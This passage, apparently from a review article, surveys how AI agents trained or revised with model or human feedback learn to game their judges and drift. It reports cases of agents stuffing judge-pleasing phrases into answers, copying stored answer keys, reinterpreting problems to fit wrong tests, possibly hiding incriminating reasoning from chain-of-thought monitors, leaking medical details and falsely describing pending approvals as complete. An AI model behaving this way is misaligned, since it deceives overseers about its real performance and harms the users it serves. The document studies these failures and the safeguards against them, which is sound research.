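$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the format is invalid} \\ 0 & \text{if the verdict is wrong} \\ 1 & \text{if only the verdict is right} \\ 1 + \lambda & \text{if the critique also matches the human one} \end{cases}$$

The bonus $\lambda$ is at most 1. To decide whether critiques match, GPT-5 mini extracts the main points from both. *Recall* is the share of the human critic's points that the judge also made, and *precision* is the share of the judge's points that the human critic made. The measure of similarity combines them, and has to exceed 0.5:

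$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

An earlier version of the reward used recall alone, which doesn't penalize extra critiques, so the judge learned to write too many. In the refund example, if the human critic's only point is that the agent ignored the purchase date, a judge that lists ten faults including this one has perfect recall. Its precision is only 0.1, so its $F_1$ is 0.18 and it gets no bonus.

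With $F_1$, longer training led the judge to exploit the reward in another way. It repeated identical critiques, and its answers became very long. The reward for critiques rose while the reward for correct verdicts fell. Repetition raises $F_1$ if the scorer counts every repeat as a match. One correct point and three wrong ones give an $F_1$ of 0.4, but stating the correct point five times raises it to 0.77. The researchers told the scoring model to check for repeated arguments first.

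Because human critiques are expensive, the team also trained a second model to predict the reward for answer pairs without them. The team had to keep training this model alongside the judge, because its predictions became less accurate as the judge's critiques changed. With these updates, the judge did about as well as one trained with human critiques for every pair. Giving the bonus only to pairs with human critiques worked worse than giving no bonus.

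The reward for critiques modestly improved the 7-billion-parameter judge's accuracy. Its average across seven benchmarks, calculated from the published scores, was 63.4 per cent with the reward and 61.6 without. The paper lists the first average as 64.8, which doesn't match its own benchmark scores. The critiques improved more noticeably. When Gemini 2.5 Pro revised programs using only the judge's critiques, 87.2 per cent passed the tests on HumanEval+, compared with 82.3 per cent using critiques from a judge trained on verdicts alone. So the human comments mattered most when the critique had to be acted on, as it does when an agent learns from feedback.

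### Cost, reliability and responsibility

| Source of feedback | Cost | Coverage | Consistency | Hard cases | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Almost nothing per check once someone has written it | Only what the available data can settle | Same verdict for the same input | Misses any fault the rule doesn't describe | The shop can show the exact rule |
| Model with a human-written rubric | Low per check, plus the work of writing criteria | The qualities on the list | Judgements can vary | Good criteria help, but the judge may misread the case | People answer for the criteria |
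| Model alone | Low | Broad, with many minor points | Comments vary between samples | Finds subtle bugs and invents others | Unclear unless a person adopts the comment |
| Person | High | Broad but selective | Reviewers disagree | Fewer invented faults, but gaps in expertise | A named person can explain the decision |
| Person with a model critic | High, since the person still reads the case | More complete than a person alone | Depends partly on what the critic suggests | Fewer invented faults than the critic alone | A named person can explain the decision |

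Feedback from a model costs far less than feedback from people. Chen's team paid 23 dollars for each comment and corrected program, which took people 27 minutes on average. Wang's team lists GPT-5 mini at 2 dollars per million tokens, so a 1,000-token comment costs a fifth of a cent, though reading a long trajectory adds to that.

Human reviewers and language models can both be inconsistent. In the ILF study, two annotators comparing selected pairs of summaries agreed on the better one 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), a language model stood in for a human expert, and both its comments and its scores were quite variable.

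The strongest reason to replace human reviewers is the amount of work. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, OpenAI's coding agent Codex opened more than 400,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a shared code base) within two months of its release. OpenAI's contractors spent 50 minutes on a short piece of code. At that rate, one person would need over 160 working years to review all the pull requests. Without a model's review, most of these changes would realistically get a hasty human review or none.

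Training could also make models better reviewers. Tayal and colleagues note that developers typically use the same model to write an answer and criticise it, and they call for models trained specifically to locate errors, give usable advice and judge their own certainty. Research on CriticGPT supports this proposal. The researchers roughly estimate that, without the special training, ChatGPT would need about 30 times as much pre-training computation to find as many inserted bugs as CriticGPT.

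However, expert comments may help strong models less. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* used the simulated expert's comments to improve a cheaper scoring model. This worked with Qwen3-8B, but with the more capable Claude Haiku 4.5, putting the comments in the prompt generally gave no advantage over a well-prompted scorer without them. That result covers two tasks, and a simulated expert can't supply knowledge that only people have.

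The case against replacement is that errors in a model's feedback can go unnoticed. A model may report bugs that don't exist, reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons or write a rubric that omits what matters, and its feedback will still look competent. People caught these errors in the studies above because they had inserted the real bugs themselves, knew the correct answer or had written their own critique. A developer who removes every person from the process can no longer measure how often the model is wrong.

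Keeping a person formally in charge may not be enough. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that agents wrote 71.6 per cent of 39,122 review comments on agent-written pull requests in popular projects. Of the comments by people, 28.4 per cent instructed an agent instead of assessing the code. Some people will have read changes without commenting, so these figures understate human oversight. Still, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites evidence that many agent-written pull requests receive no recorded review, and a person who has only steered the agent has not checked its work independently.

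Most of the controlled evidence comes from short programs, summaries and pairs of answers. McAleese's team did not test code spread over several files or bugs spread over many lines. The pull requests are closer to real agent work, but nobody randomly assigned human and model reviewers to the same changes. None of these studies compares human and model reviewers on long trajectories and then measures whose feedback improves an agent more.

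The shop can divide the refund agent's work without waiting for that experiment. The refund tool should reject late payments, and a model can check every message against criteria the staff wrote. A person should decide disputed refunds and read a random sample of the conversations the model approved. Someone who read only the flagged conversations would find the model's false alarms but miss the misleading refusals it approved.

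## How do these loops learn to please the reviewer instead of doing the task?

A judge that sometimes approves a misleading refusal does limited damage if the shop only uses it to flag conversations. The damage grows if the shop also uses the judge's scores to improve the refund agent, because the loop keeps and builds on changes that the judge overrates.

Pleasing the reviewer instead of doing the task is *reward hacking*, or raising a score without improving what it was meant to measure, or even while making it worse. Researchers have mostly studied it in training, which changes the model's weights, but *in-context reward hacking* arises through text in the prompt, with no change to the weights.

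### Revision is a search for a higher score

Suppose the refund agent drafts a message, a judge scores it and comments on it, and the agent writes a new version. The weights stay the same, but the loop is still searching for text that scores higher. The judge's score $s$ is the sum of the draft's real quality $q$ and the judge's error $e$:

$$s = q + e$$

A draft can score well because it is good or because the judge overrates it, and keeping the drafts with the highest scores favours both. In a simple model, quality and error vary independently across drafts, each with a normal distribution around zero. The expected quality of a draft with score $s$ is then

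$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid s] = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}\, s$$

where $\sigma_q$ and $\sigma_e$ are the standard deviations of quality and error. If the two are equal, half of any gain in the score is real. If the errors have twice the standard deviation of the quality, only a fifth is.

In this model, quality rises more slowly than the score but never falls, so the model leaves out cases where pleasing the judge makes the agent do the task worse. For example, if the judge overrates reassuring messages, the agent may promise a customer money that the shop doesn't owe her.

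Written feedback speeds up this search too, since a reviewer may simply tell the agent to sound more reassuring.

### Essays that improved only in the judge's scores

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) tested this on 23 college application essays written by people. One model acted as both judge and author. The judge scored each essay from 1 to 10 against a written rubric and suggested improvements, and the author rewrote it. After five rounds, the researchers compared the judge's scores with ratings from people with a background in the humanities. Three of these people rated each version by the same rubric, without seeing earlier versions.

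With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then climbed well above the human ratings, which fell in the last round. The judge's scores and the human ratings both kept rising for grammar and punctuation, but the human ratings for depth, detail and style stalled after one revision or declined later.

The gap between the judge's scores and the human scores appeared when judge and author saw the same number of earlier rounds, and it was larger when both saw three rounds instead of one. When they saw different numbers of rounds, the gap was not statistically significant. The researchers suspect that a model playing both roles makes the same mistakes about quality in each, especially when both roles read the same history. Another copy of the judge, which saw one essay at a time and took no part in the revisions, gave scores close to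 the human ones, so the judge's general leniency can't explain the whole gap.

GPT-4 showed a milder version of the problem. It overrated the revised essays too, but the human ratings rose again in the later rounds.

Another 2024 study, *Feedback Loops with Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, by a different Pan with Jones and colleagues, had a model revise tweets to attract more engagement. They reported that the tweets also became more toxic, as measured with simulated people. This happened because engagement left out harm altogether, so even a perfect measurement of it would have rewarded toxic tweets. In the essay experiment, by contrast, the problem was that the judge misjudged the quality it was supposed to measure.

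*Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues, 2024) tested models on a task where only cheating could earn a high reward. Repeated reflection on low rewards raised the share of runs with cheating from almost none to as much as 97 per cent. GPT-4o mini, which had never cheated in 10,000 single attempts, cheated in 2 per cent of runs with repeated reflection.

### Newer models still follow wrong feedback

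In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 184 programming problems. For each problem, they swapped the expected outputs of two visible tests, so that no correct program could pass either one. The model wrote a program, then repeatedly saw one failing test and revised the program. Correct hidden tests measured the program's real quality.

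All six models' accuracy fell over the rounds when some of the tests were wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had improved steadily with unaltered tests, kept getting worse. GPT-5 tended to change its program to fit a wrong test, then change it back when a correct test failed.

The models rarely wrote the expected output directly into the program. In most of them, the most common fault was reinterpreting the problem so that the wrong test made sense, then solving that different problem. This is harder to notice than a hard-coded answer because the new program looks like a genuine solution.

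Reinforcement learning made the models more dependent on test results. In a version of Qwen3 8B trained on ordinary feedback, the number of faulty changes rose from 229 to 855. Adding examples with wrong tests to the training data reduced that number to 85. The model trained with these examples improved on the altered problems over the rounds, from 47.7 to 50.5 per cent accuracy, while the model trained without them fell from 47.0 to 41.4 per cent. However, the model trained with wrong tests did slightly worse on a separate programming benchmark where the feedback was correct, so training an agent to resist bad feedback can make it less responsive to good feedback.

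The wrong information in this experiment came from tests rather than a judge. It is debatable whether following it counts as hacking, since a programmer whose code fails a test might also conclude that they had misread the problem, but the loop still moves away from the task. The experiment didn't repeat the essay study's human ratings, so it doesn't show whether newer models still overrate their own revised essays.

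### Training against a judge that has no answer key

Training can build the same failure into a model's weights. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) describes training Gemma-3-12B on school mathematics problems, using the model's own verdicts as the reward. In three of five runs, the share of answers the judge passed rose sharply after one round of training. In one of these runs, it rose from 65.2 to 81.3 per cent, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 24 per cent.

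Using a different judge did not solve the problem. In the same run, a Qwen3-4B judge that had played no part in the training passed 34.5 per cent of the wrong answers before training and 61.7 per cent afterwards. This contrasts with the essay study, which had suggested that a judge with a fresh view is harder to mislead.

Having the verifier solve each problem before it saw the agent's answer did work. In three runs, it passed only about 0.5 per cent of wrong answers, and its pass rate stayed within one problem of the true accuracy. This removed the false progress, but the agent made no real progress either. Its accuracy started at 24.2 per cent and ended the three runs at 21.1, 25.8 and 23.1 per cent. The method also requires a verifier that can solve the task itself, which is a demanding requirement when the task is long.

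### Weights, selection and prompts

A developer can raise a score by training the model's weights, selecting the highest-scoring of several outputs, or rewriting a prompt. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares how vulnerable these methods are to reward hacking. It uses mathematics, published evidence and a small numerical example, but includes no new experiments on language models.

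It is tempting to suppose that the method which changes the agent most is the most dangerous. Let $d$ be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new policy and the starting policy, and let the gap $g$ be the average score minus the average true quality. If the judge's errors on individual outputs span a range of width $M$, then

$$|g_{\text{new}} - g_{\text{start}}| \le M\sqrt{d/2}$$

This limits how much extra error a small change can introduce, but a larger change doesn't have to introduce more. Wahi shows this with an example of three possible outputs, all worthless, where the judge gives the second a score of 1. The starting policy produces each output a third of the time, so the gap is 0.33. One method can move a distance of 0.280, to probabilities of 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15, which lowers the gap to 0.15. Another can move only 0.013, to 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27, which raises the gap to 0.40.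 The worst possible gap is therefore 0.33 for the first method, if it stays where it started, and 0.40 for the second.

The arithmetic is right and establishes the logical point. But the first method's change lowers the score from 0.33 to 0.15, so nobody trying to raise the score would make it. A fairer test includes only changes an optimiser would choose.

Wahi's larger example allows such a test. It has five possible outputs and represents prompt editing in simplified form, as picking the highest-scoring policy within a fixed limit. One judge overrates two rare outputs, and the other overrates the most common one. The distances and gaps in the table follow from the published probabilities and scores.

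| Judge's main error | Distance moved | True quality | Increase in the gap | Largest increase the formula allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overrates two rare outputs | 1.22 | 0.31 to 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| Overrates the commonest output | 0.44 | 0.31 to 0.04 | 0.39 | 0.44 |

With the second judge, the policy moved about a third as far but did far more harm, because the overrated output was already common. So the claim holds under the fairer test, at least when the judges differ.

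With a single judge, distance is a better guide to how much the gap grows. For the judge that overrates rare outputs, selecting the best of 16 outputs moves the policy by 1.68 and increases the gap by 0.24. The most flexible method, a stand-in for training the weights, moves it by 2.66 at its strongest setting and increases the gap by 0.53. Both figures are higher than the prompt's. Limiting distance is therefore a sensible precaution, but developers can't conclude from distance that prompts are safer than weights unless they also know where the judge goes wrong.

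The precaution is also harder to apply when editing a prompt than in training, where a developer can penalise the divergence directly. Limiting the number of edits to a prompt doesn't limit the change in behaviour, because one new line can change how an agent handles every case.

Combining the methods can carry an error from one to the next. If a prompt produces more answers of a kind the reviewer overrates, selection will pick those answers more often, and training on them will then build that tendency into the model's weights. Wahi recommends testing the combined system even when the developer has tested every part.

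### Feedback on private reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a *chain of thought*, before they act or answer. This text can reveal intentions that are hidden in the final message. For example, the refund agent might write that the customer will complain about the 30-day rule, so blaming the manufacturer will be easier. A monitor that reads this reasoning can report the deception.

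If training punishes the thought, the agent may learn to stop writing it down but still blame the manufacturer. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* (OpenAI, May 2026) describes the risk that rewarding well-behaved reasoning could teach a model to leave out incriminating thoughts when it misbehaves. OpenAI says its earlier research showed that this can happen.

OpenAI had a policy against such grading, but found that scores based partly on private reasoning had accidentally affected training runs for several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear loss in how well monitors could detect misbehaviour from the reasoning, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's outside assessment, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, mostly agrees with the analysis.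 So harm is a well-founded concern when such training is strong or prolonged, but a limited amount of accidental grading may do little damage.

OpenAI kept its policy, and in September 2026 it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, initial guidelines that call for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. One guideline, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports, is that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that models don't learn to evade monitoring. The accidental grading shows why developers also need a technical check that graders can't see that reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company also tests how well monitors can detect unsafe behaviour during training and before deployment.

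These documents are about scores, but written feedback could have the same effect if a developer trains an agent on a reviewer's objections to its reasoning. A cautious developer would let a monitor read the reasoning but show the reviewer only the actions, tool outputs and messages. The reviewer then has less evidence about why a step went wrong, which makes credit assignment harder.

### A prompt-rewriting system in production

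*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes automatic loops that rewrote prompts over several months of commercial use. Most of the work was reviewing contracts and checking them against company policy, but one loop adjusted the prompt of a judge that rated software.

This is a single author's account of ten small test suites, most with fewer than 20 cases. All the models came from one family, each pass rate comes from a single run, and outsiders can't reproduce the results because the systems are private. Of the 54 reference labels for code quality, 15 came from people and 39 from a model calibrated to their scores. The report is good evidence that the failures below can occur, but it can't show how common they are.

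Several failures began with a biased judge. One judge gave a program 4 out of 5 for robustness and praised its conventional naming. A human expert gave it 1 because it kept claiming memory without releasing it and would crash under sustained use. In another case, the code silently discarded every error, and the judge praised this as defensive. Such *leniency* is especially easy to exploit through optimisation because the judge errs in the same direction every time.

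Another judge misjudged severity. An agent reported that a contract contained a forbidden 36-month term with automatic renewal, but the judge failed the agent for not also reporting a stray semicolon. Judges also rejected valid explanations that didn't contain an expected phrase. Wahi cites earlier research which found that judges may favour longer answers, answers in a particular position, or text written by their own model.

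The judge's preference for expected phrases led to the clearest case of reward hacking. The *optimiser*, the model that rewrote the agent's prompt, added an instruction to begin every explanation with a fixed passage full of the judge's preferred terms. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent, but the agent's precision at identifying defects did not change.

The size of that jump is uncertain because no suite size Wahi reports can produce both percentages. Unless the figures pool several suites, the number of scored explanations changed between measurements. The flat precision matters more, since it shows that the higher score didn't reflect better work.

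A second loop was supposed to bring the software judge's ratings closer to the reference scores. The optimiser replaced the judge's whole rubric with a placeholder. Without a rubric, the judge wrote text with no ratings, and the program that read its output recorded a 3 for every quality. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points, so the loop promoted the broken prompt.

For example, suppose experts rate four programs 2, 3, 3 and 4, and the judge rates them 4, 4, 2 and 5, for an average error of 1.25. If the judge instead gave every program a 3, its average error would fall to 0.5, but its ratings would no longer distinguish good programs from bad ones.

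In a third case, a bug in the program that imported human decisions labelled some faulty contracts as acceptable, including one that lacked compulsory tax clauses. The agent correctly reported the omission, but the judge counted the report as a false alarm because of the wrong label. The optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt. A better judge wouldn't have prevented this, because the judge had applied the label correctly.

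Agents that could reach stored answer keys also copied from them, and their perfect scores concealed much weaker real performance.

### Separate roles and fixed checks

Wahi's response was to divide up the powers of the loop. One model diagnoses failures but may not write prompt text. The optimiser drafts a small change but can't run or apply it. A third model, the *Teacher*, approves or rejects the draft. Only a coordinating agent can run tests and edit the prompt, and it has to follow fixed rules. For a prompt $S$ and a proposed change $p$, it applies the change only if

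$$M(p) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad T(p) = 1$$

Here $M$ is 1 if the change passes every mechanical check, and $T$ is 1 if the Teacher approves it. After the change, the coordinating agent runs the training cases again and keeps the new prompt only if their pass rate $R$ has not fallen:

$$R(S \oplus p) \ge R(S)$$

The mechanical checks count edits and examples, look for instructions to use forbidden tools, and confirm that the prompt still asks for the same output format. A change that fails a check is rejected even if the Teacher approves it. A format check like this should catch a prompt like the one without a rubric, and a model's arguments cannot change the result. Wahi does not measure how much the separation of roles contributes by itself.

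Rerunning the tests uses far more tokens than the discussion between the models. In a run with 100 cases, the tests used about 45 million tokens, while diagnosing the failures, drafting the change and approving it used about 15,000.

### Held-out cases and cases that nobody should pass

The system also keeps a held-out set, fixed at the start, and reports only the overall pass rate on it. In the run with 100 cases, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on the 19 held-out ones. Wahi treats the similar gains as evidence that the improvement generalised, but the evidence is weak because 10.5 points is only two of the 19 cases, and repeating an unchanged test typically moved the result by up to one case.

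Held-out cases can show that a prompt is overfitted to particular examples. They may not expose a phrase that raises scores on every case, because the same judge scores them. Wahi acknowledges this in the comparison of methods. The stock phrases would probably have passed both the held-out test and the rule that the training pass rate must not fall. A separate measure, the agent's precision at finding defects, revealed the problem.

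As another safeguard, the system now deliberately includes cases that an agent can't pass honestly, and a perfect score triggers an investigation. The idea came from a mistake in one contract case, whose reference answer treated an ordinary full stop as a serious violation. No honest analysis would give that answer, so an agent that passed the case had probably seen the answer key. This is how Wahi discovered the copying.

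A pass on an impossible case can also come from a software error, so developers should investigate before concluding that the agent cheated. An agent could also avoid detection by failing the impossible case and copying the answers to the others. Developers should keep impossible cases out of the main quality score, because including them would reward the agent for a wrong answer.

### Reasons before scores

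Some of Wahi's attempts to repair the judge were much less successful than others. Over six rounds, the software judge's exact agreement with the reference labels went as follows:

| Round | Change to the judge's prompt | Exact agreement | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 46.3% | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions | 44.4% | 0.69 |
| 3 | Lower scores for one kind of memory fault | 46.3% | 0.69 |
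| 4 | Instructions to check its reasoning | 44.4% | 0.65 |
| 5 | Lower scores for another kind of memory fault | 42.6% | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score | 51.9% | 0.57 |

The last change only reversed the order of the score and the reasons, with the rubric unchanged. A plausible explanation is that a model writes one token after another, so a score that comes first can't depend on the reasons that follow, and those reasons may merely justify it.

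The rise from 42.6 to 51.9 per cent is measured from the worst round. It amounts to five more matches out of 54, or three more than with the original rubric. Changing the order of the output takes almost no effort and is worth trying, but this result needs to be repeated with more cases and other models.

The final prompt also shows a sign of overfitting. It had reached 80 per cent agreement, or 12 matches, on the 15 directories of code used to tune it. If those 15 are among the 54, the prompt matched only 16 of the other 39, or about 41 per cent.

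### What the 13 rejections show

Over about 50 rounds of improvement on the ten suites, the system logged 13 rejections or reversals.

| Reason | Number |
|---|---|
| The pass rate fell after the change | 6 |
| The change told the agent to read files or run commands | 3 |
| The change added too many examples | 2 |
| A placeholder replaced the rubric | 1 |
| An agent passed an unpassable case | 1 |

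Wahi counts each as a harmful change that the system stopped, but at least three don't fit that description. Both rejections for too many examples happened because the optimiser's instructions allowed three examples per round and the mechanical check allowed only one. The list also includes the placeholder, but Wahi reports elsewhere that the loop promoted that prompt and only a human audit caught it.

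The six falls in the pass rate are the most informative. In each case, the change had passed the mechanical checks and the Teacher had approved it. One change cut a suite's pass rate from 88.9 to 33.3 per cent. The Teacher reads the text of a change and can't reliably predict its effect, so rerunning the agent caught more bad changes than any other check.

Three of the eleven kinds of failure in the report still have no mechanical fix. In one, the judge misjudges severity, and in another, it rejects a correct explanation because of its wording.

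The Teacher also judges drafts, so an optimiser can learn to please it. When the Teacher rejects a draft, the optimiser gets up to three attempts to revise it and retains the earlier objections. A draft that passes on the third attempt may be better, or it may only be more likely to win the Teacher's approval. Limiting retries and scanning for forbidden instructions both reduce this risk but don't remove it. The scan finds only the wordings that its author anticipated.

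Wahi proposes splitting the judge into four roles. One model would list the facts, a second would argue for the work, a third would argue against it, and a fourth would decide. Proven faults would limit the score no matter how persuasive the defence was. Nobody has tested this design, and Wahi warns that a debate between models can increase their confidence without making them more accurate.

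## How does an agent drift as feedback accumulates?

*Drift* is an unintended change in an agent's behaviour over many rounds of feedback. It can accompany reward hacking, but it can also occur when the agent isn't exploiting any score. Even if every comment is accurate and every edit suits the case that prompted it, the agent may end up doing things nobody wanted. Notes can lose detail when a model keeps rewriting them, lessons can spread to cases they don't fit, and a store of past successes can make the agent less careful about safety.

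### Notes that shrink

Some systems keep all of an agent's lessons in one document and have a model rewrite the whole document after every task. Even a careful model will sometimes drop something. If each rewrite keeps a given detail with a probability of 0.98, the chance that the detail survives 60 rewrites is

$$0.98^{60} \approx 0.30$$

The shop's exception for faulty goods could disappear from the refund agent's notes this way, even if no reviewer ever objected to it.

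The loss can also be sudden. Zhang and colleagues, whose ACE method stores lessons as separate items, ran an older method called Dynamic Cheatsheet on AppWorld. At step 60, the notes were 18,282 tokens long and the agent's accuracy was 66.7 per cent. The next rewrite cut the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1 per cent, below the 63.7 per cent the agent had scored with no notes. Zhang's team calls this *context collapse*. One case is too little to estimate how often it happens.

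A controlled comparison gives stronger evidence that full rewrites lose useful material. On AppWorld's normal-difficulty tests, the agent averaged 53.3 per cent with its original prompt. ACE raised this to 70.3 per cent when it added and edited separate items, but only to 56.9 per cent without doing so. Most of the gain therefore depended on how the system stored its lessons, though the comparison covers only one model on one benchmark.

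Rewriting can also turn specific advice into truisms. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research on prompts for writing software tests, in which repeated optimisation kept producing near-identical instructions such as "Create unit tests to ensure methods behave as expected". The refund agent's instructions might similarly become "Handle refunds according to shop policy", which is correct but omits the step of counting the days.

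### Lessons that spread

In this invented example, the refund agent starts with the 30-day rule and handles three new customers. Each time, a reviewer makes a fair comment and a model turns it into a standing instruction.

| Round | What the agent did | Reviewer's comment | New instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refused a refund on a broken kettle bought 40 days earlier | The shop takes back faulty goods after 30 days | The 30-day limit doesn't apply to faulty goods |
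| 2 | Demanded a photo of a lamp after the customer explained that the switch had snapped off | Her description was enough | Accept the customer's description of a fault |
| 3 | Refused to help a customer who complained that the zip on her jacket jammed | She was reporting a fault | Treat complaints about a product as reports of a fault |

In round 4, a customer writes that she doesn't like the sound of the headphones she bought 94 days ago. The agent treats her complaint as a report of a fault, accepts her description, waives the 30-day limit and refunds her 80 euros. This is the kind of late refund that the first reviewer objected to, even though all three later comments were right.

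The problem arose when the model turned the comments into instructions. The reviewer was talking about a snapped switch and a jammed zip, but the instructions cover any description and any complaint. Each instruction is only a little too broad, but together they cancel the 30-day rule for anyone who complains.

To reveal this, the developer would need a test in which a customer asks for a late refund and complains about something that isn't a fault. Keeping the original late refund as a permanent test wouldn't be enough, because that customer had only changed her mind and the agent would still refuse her.

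*SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) found similar instructions in personal assistants that edit their own files. An assistant running on Grok 4.3 stored an instruction to treat health, financial and insurance details as shareable whenever its user was coordinating plans with family. When the user later asked it to tell a friend that she might be late for dinner, its note named the user's doctor, clinic and type of medical examination. She had asked for the "complete context" of her appointment, so the stored instruction wasn't the only cause, but the same model without stored changes handled the request safely.

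In another case, Kimi K2.5 stored a rule to assume the standard limits of delegated authority when a task needed approval. It then drafted an email that described the internal approvals as complete, although the vendor record was still pending.

### Testing for harm from the updates themselves

Das and colleagues call this problem *endogenous misalignment*. It means that the process of updating an agent makes it less safe under realistic tasks and feedback, with no attacker involved. Let $J(A)$ be the expected share of tasks on which agent $A$ respects the relevant safety constraint. Safety has declined after $K$ updates if

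$$J(A_K) < J(A_0)$$

and the misalignment is endogenous if the updates caused the decline.

The benchmark has 480 tasks, in 48 sequences of ten, set in a simulated personal workspace with email, calendars, health records and bank data. The sequences cover four areas of work and private life, four kinds of harm and three places where the agent can store changes (its instructions, memory and tools). In each sequence, the agent may update itself during five ordinary tasks and then faces five safety tests. The agent gets up to three attempts at each ordinary task, and a model judge comments on how well it did. The agent never receives feedback on safety.

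The researchers tested Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna, each alongside a copy that couldn't update itself. The table combines the results for all three models.

| Result on the safety tests | Without updates | With updates |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, final tests | 257 of 720 | 340 of 720 |
| Safety failures, final tests | 0 of 720 | 316 of 720 |
| Safety failures, all versions tried | 833 of 3,435 | 1,105 of 3,435 |

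The unchanged agent's failure rate is zero because of how the researchers chose the tests. They started with tests that this agent passed, then revised them up to five times to find versions that only the updated agent failed. The updated agents' failure rate of 43.9 per cent therefore shows that researchers can find many such failures by searching for them, but it doesn't estimate how often they occur in ordinary use.

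The last row is a fairer comparison because it includes every version tried during the search. The agent failed in 24.3 per cent of these attempts without updates and 32.2 per cent with them, although the search still targeted the updated agent's weaknesses. In 242 attempts, only the unchanged agent failed, so updates sometimes made the agent safer.

The updated agents also completed more tasks, so a developer who monitored only completion would have seen an improvement and kept the updates. In the final tests, the failure rate was highest when agents changed their tools, at 55.8 per cent, compared with 38.8 per cent for instructions and 37.1 per cent for memory. One new tool, for example, hid private details only if the agent requested it. A person who checked the agent's written instructions could easily miss this.

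### Successes that weaken refusals

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested whether experience with harmless work could weaken an agent's safety behaviour. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds on 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, and drew strategies from its attempts. The researchers then put these strategies in the agent's prompt and gave it 160 requests for malicious code.

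Without the notes, the agent refused 159 of 160 requests (99.4 per cent), and one attack (0.6 per cent) succeeded. With the notes, it refused 87 requests (54.4 per cent), and 33 attacks (20.6 per cent) succeeded. The other 40 responses were neither refusals nor successful attacks.

One plausible explanation is that the notes contained many examples of carrying out requests and few or none of refusing them. But the prompt also told the agent to use its strategies and memories to help complete the current task, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of this wording from that of the notes.

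A second experiment covered sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In each of 40 cases, the agent's memory held three past successes and three failures. Leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, followed what had worked before at the expense of the user or the business in more than 60 per cent of cases. In one medical case, the agent told a person who had been shot to breathe deeply. Without the memory, none of the seven models behaved unsafely in any case.

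Shao and colleagues call this reward hacking. The customer-service prompt encouraged it by defining success as a satisfaction score of at least 90 and listing how often each action had succeeded. The coding experiment is clearer evidence of drift without reward hacking, because nothing rewarded the agent for writing malware.

The researchers wrote the memories for those 40 cases by hand. In a longer experiment, a service agent built on Qwen2.5-72B started with an empty memory and handled 100 simulated requests. After each one, an evaluator model wrote a score and comments, which went into the agent's memory. Every ten rounds, the researchers tested the agent on ten further requests. Its safety was stable at first, then collapsed at round 60.

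Judging by the logs, the agent seems to have drifted because it received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60, and then began to associate refunds with high ratings. To confirm this, the researchers would need to delete that entry and repeat the run several times.

Changes to the weights produced a more gradual decline. When Shao and colleagues trained models on coding tasks that the models had set themselves, safety fell over 200 steps. A fault also builds up in the weights in the self-distillation loop, where the teacher copies its student's growing confidence. A developer may spot such a trend early, but a single entry in an agent's memory can change its behaviour between two tests.

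Drift can also occur without stored experience. Shao's team used a search program to improve a coding agent's steps over 20 rounds, guided only by results on ordinary programming tasks. The best version wrote three solutions and combined them. Its refusal rate for malicious requests fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent. The final step tended to favour the most detailed solution, which is sensible for ordinary code but makes malware more complete.

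### A further test with newer models

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, ran the 40-case memory experiment with 11 newer models. Their run isn't an independent check of the experiment's design, because Shuai Shao, Dongrui Liu and Jing Shao co-wrote both papers and both experiments used Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge.

The table shows the share of unsafe responses, averaged from the individual models' results. In the last column, the prompt also contained safety instructions.

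| Domain | No memory | Memory | Memory and safety instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 48.2% | 80.9% | 53.6% |
| Customer service | 0.9% | 89.1% | 80.0% |
| Medicine | 0.0% | 63.6% | 55.5% |
| Finance | 0.9% | 31.8% | 23.6% |

The effect was largest in customer service. In sales, almost half the responses were unsafe even without memory, so memory can't explain all the failures there. In the earlier study, the rate without memory was zero. The difference could come from the newer models or from how the researchers ran the comparison.

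GPT-5.2 gave unsafe responses in every sales and service case with memory, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave none in any domain. Stored successes therefore don't necessarily make an agent unsafe, at least in these cases. All the results for individual models and domains are multiples of ten percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

Another experiment in the same paper found no decline in safety. Agents spent 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and could rewrite their own core instructions. The researchers then gave one agent's rewritten instructions to four models and tried to manipulate the models with 30 deceptive web pages. None of the four became more vulnerable, and the success rate of attacks on Qwen3-32B fell from 53.3 to 33.3 per cent.

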